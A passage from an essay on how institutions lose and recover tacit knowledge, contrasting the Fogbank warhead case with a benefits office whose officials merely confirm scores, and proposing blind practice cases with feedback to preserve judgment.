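When people still need the knowledge, the most important factor seems to be whether they can tell they have recovered it. The chemists could test each batch, and bomb makers can see whether a bomb explodes. Dov has no comparable test, because a woman the office wrongly refuses may go away without objecting. The office could give him one by fully investigating a random sample of refusals each month. Otherwise, he might reconstruct a plausible but wrong purpose for the rule and apply it confidently for years without finding out.

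Recovery also has to be worth the money and happen in time. A government will pay $69 million for a warhead component and wait a year for it. Nobody would spend that much to recover an address rule, though an office can write a new rule for far less than a navy would spend designing a new warhead. A woman who will lose her room in 30 days cannot wait for the office to recover the old rule or write a new one.

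A break also becomes more dangerous if people lose the general skills they would need to repair it. The Fogbank team had lost one recipe but still knew chemistry. Dov can reconstruct Ana's reasons because he knows how to read a case file, question a claimant's story and tell a good reason from a bad one. If a whole generation of officials only ever confirms scores, the office may have nobody left who can do these things. Heidari and Mohseni similarly say that a scientific community has to reproduce its capacity to understand in each new generation and cannot rely on archived results.

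The experiments on learners suggest that this is a real risk, though none lasted long enough to show it happening. The office could guard against it with Bainbridge's remedy. Each official would decide two files a day before seeing the score, spend half an hour on each, and later learn from a full investigation whether she was right. The two files would take an hour, in which an official working at Carla's pace could confirm 25. The exercise would give her practice and feedback even if she never met Ana or Ben. If the last person who understood the criteria left, the office would then have a good chance of finding someone like Dov among its own staff.
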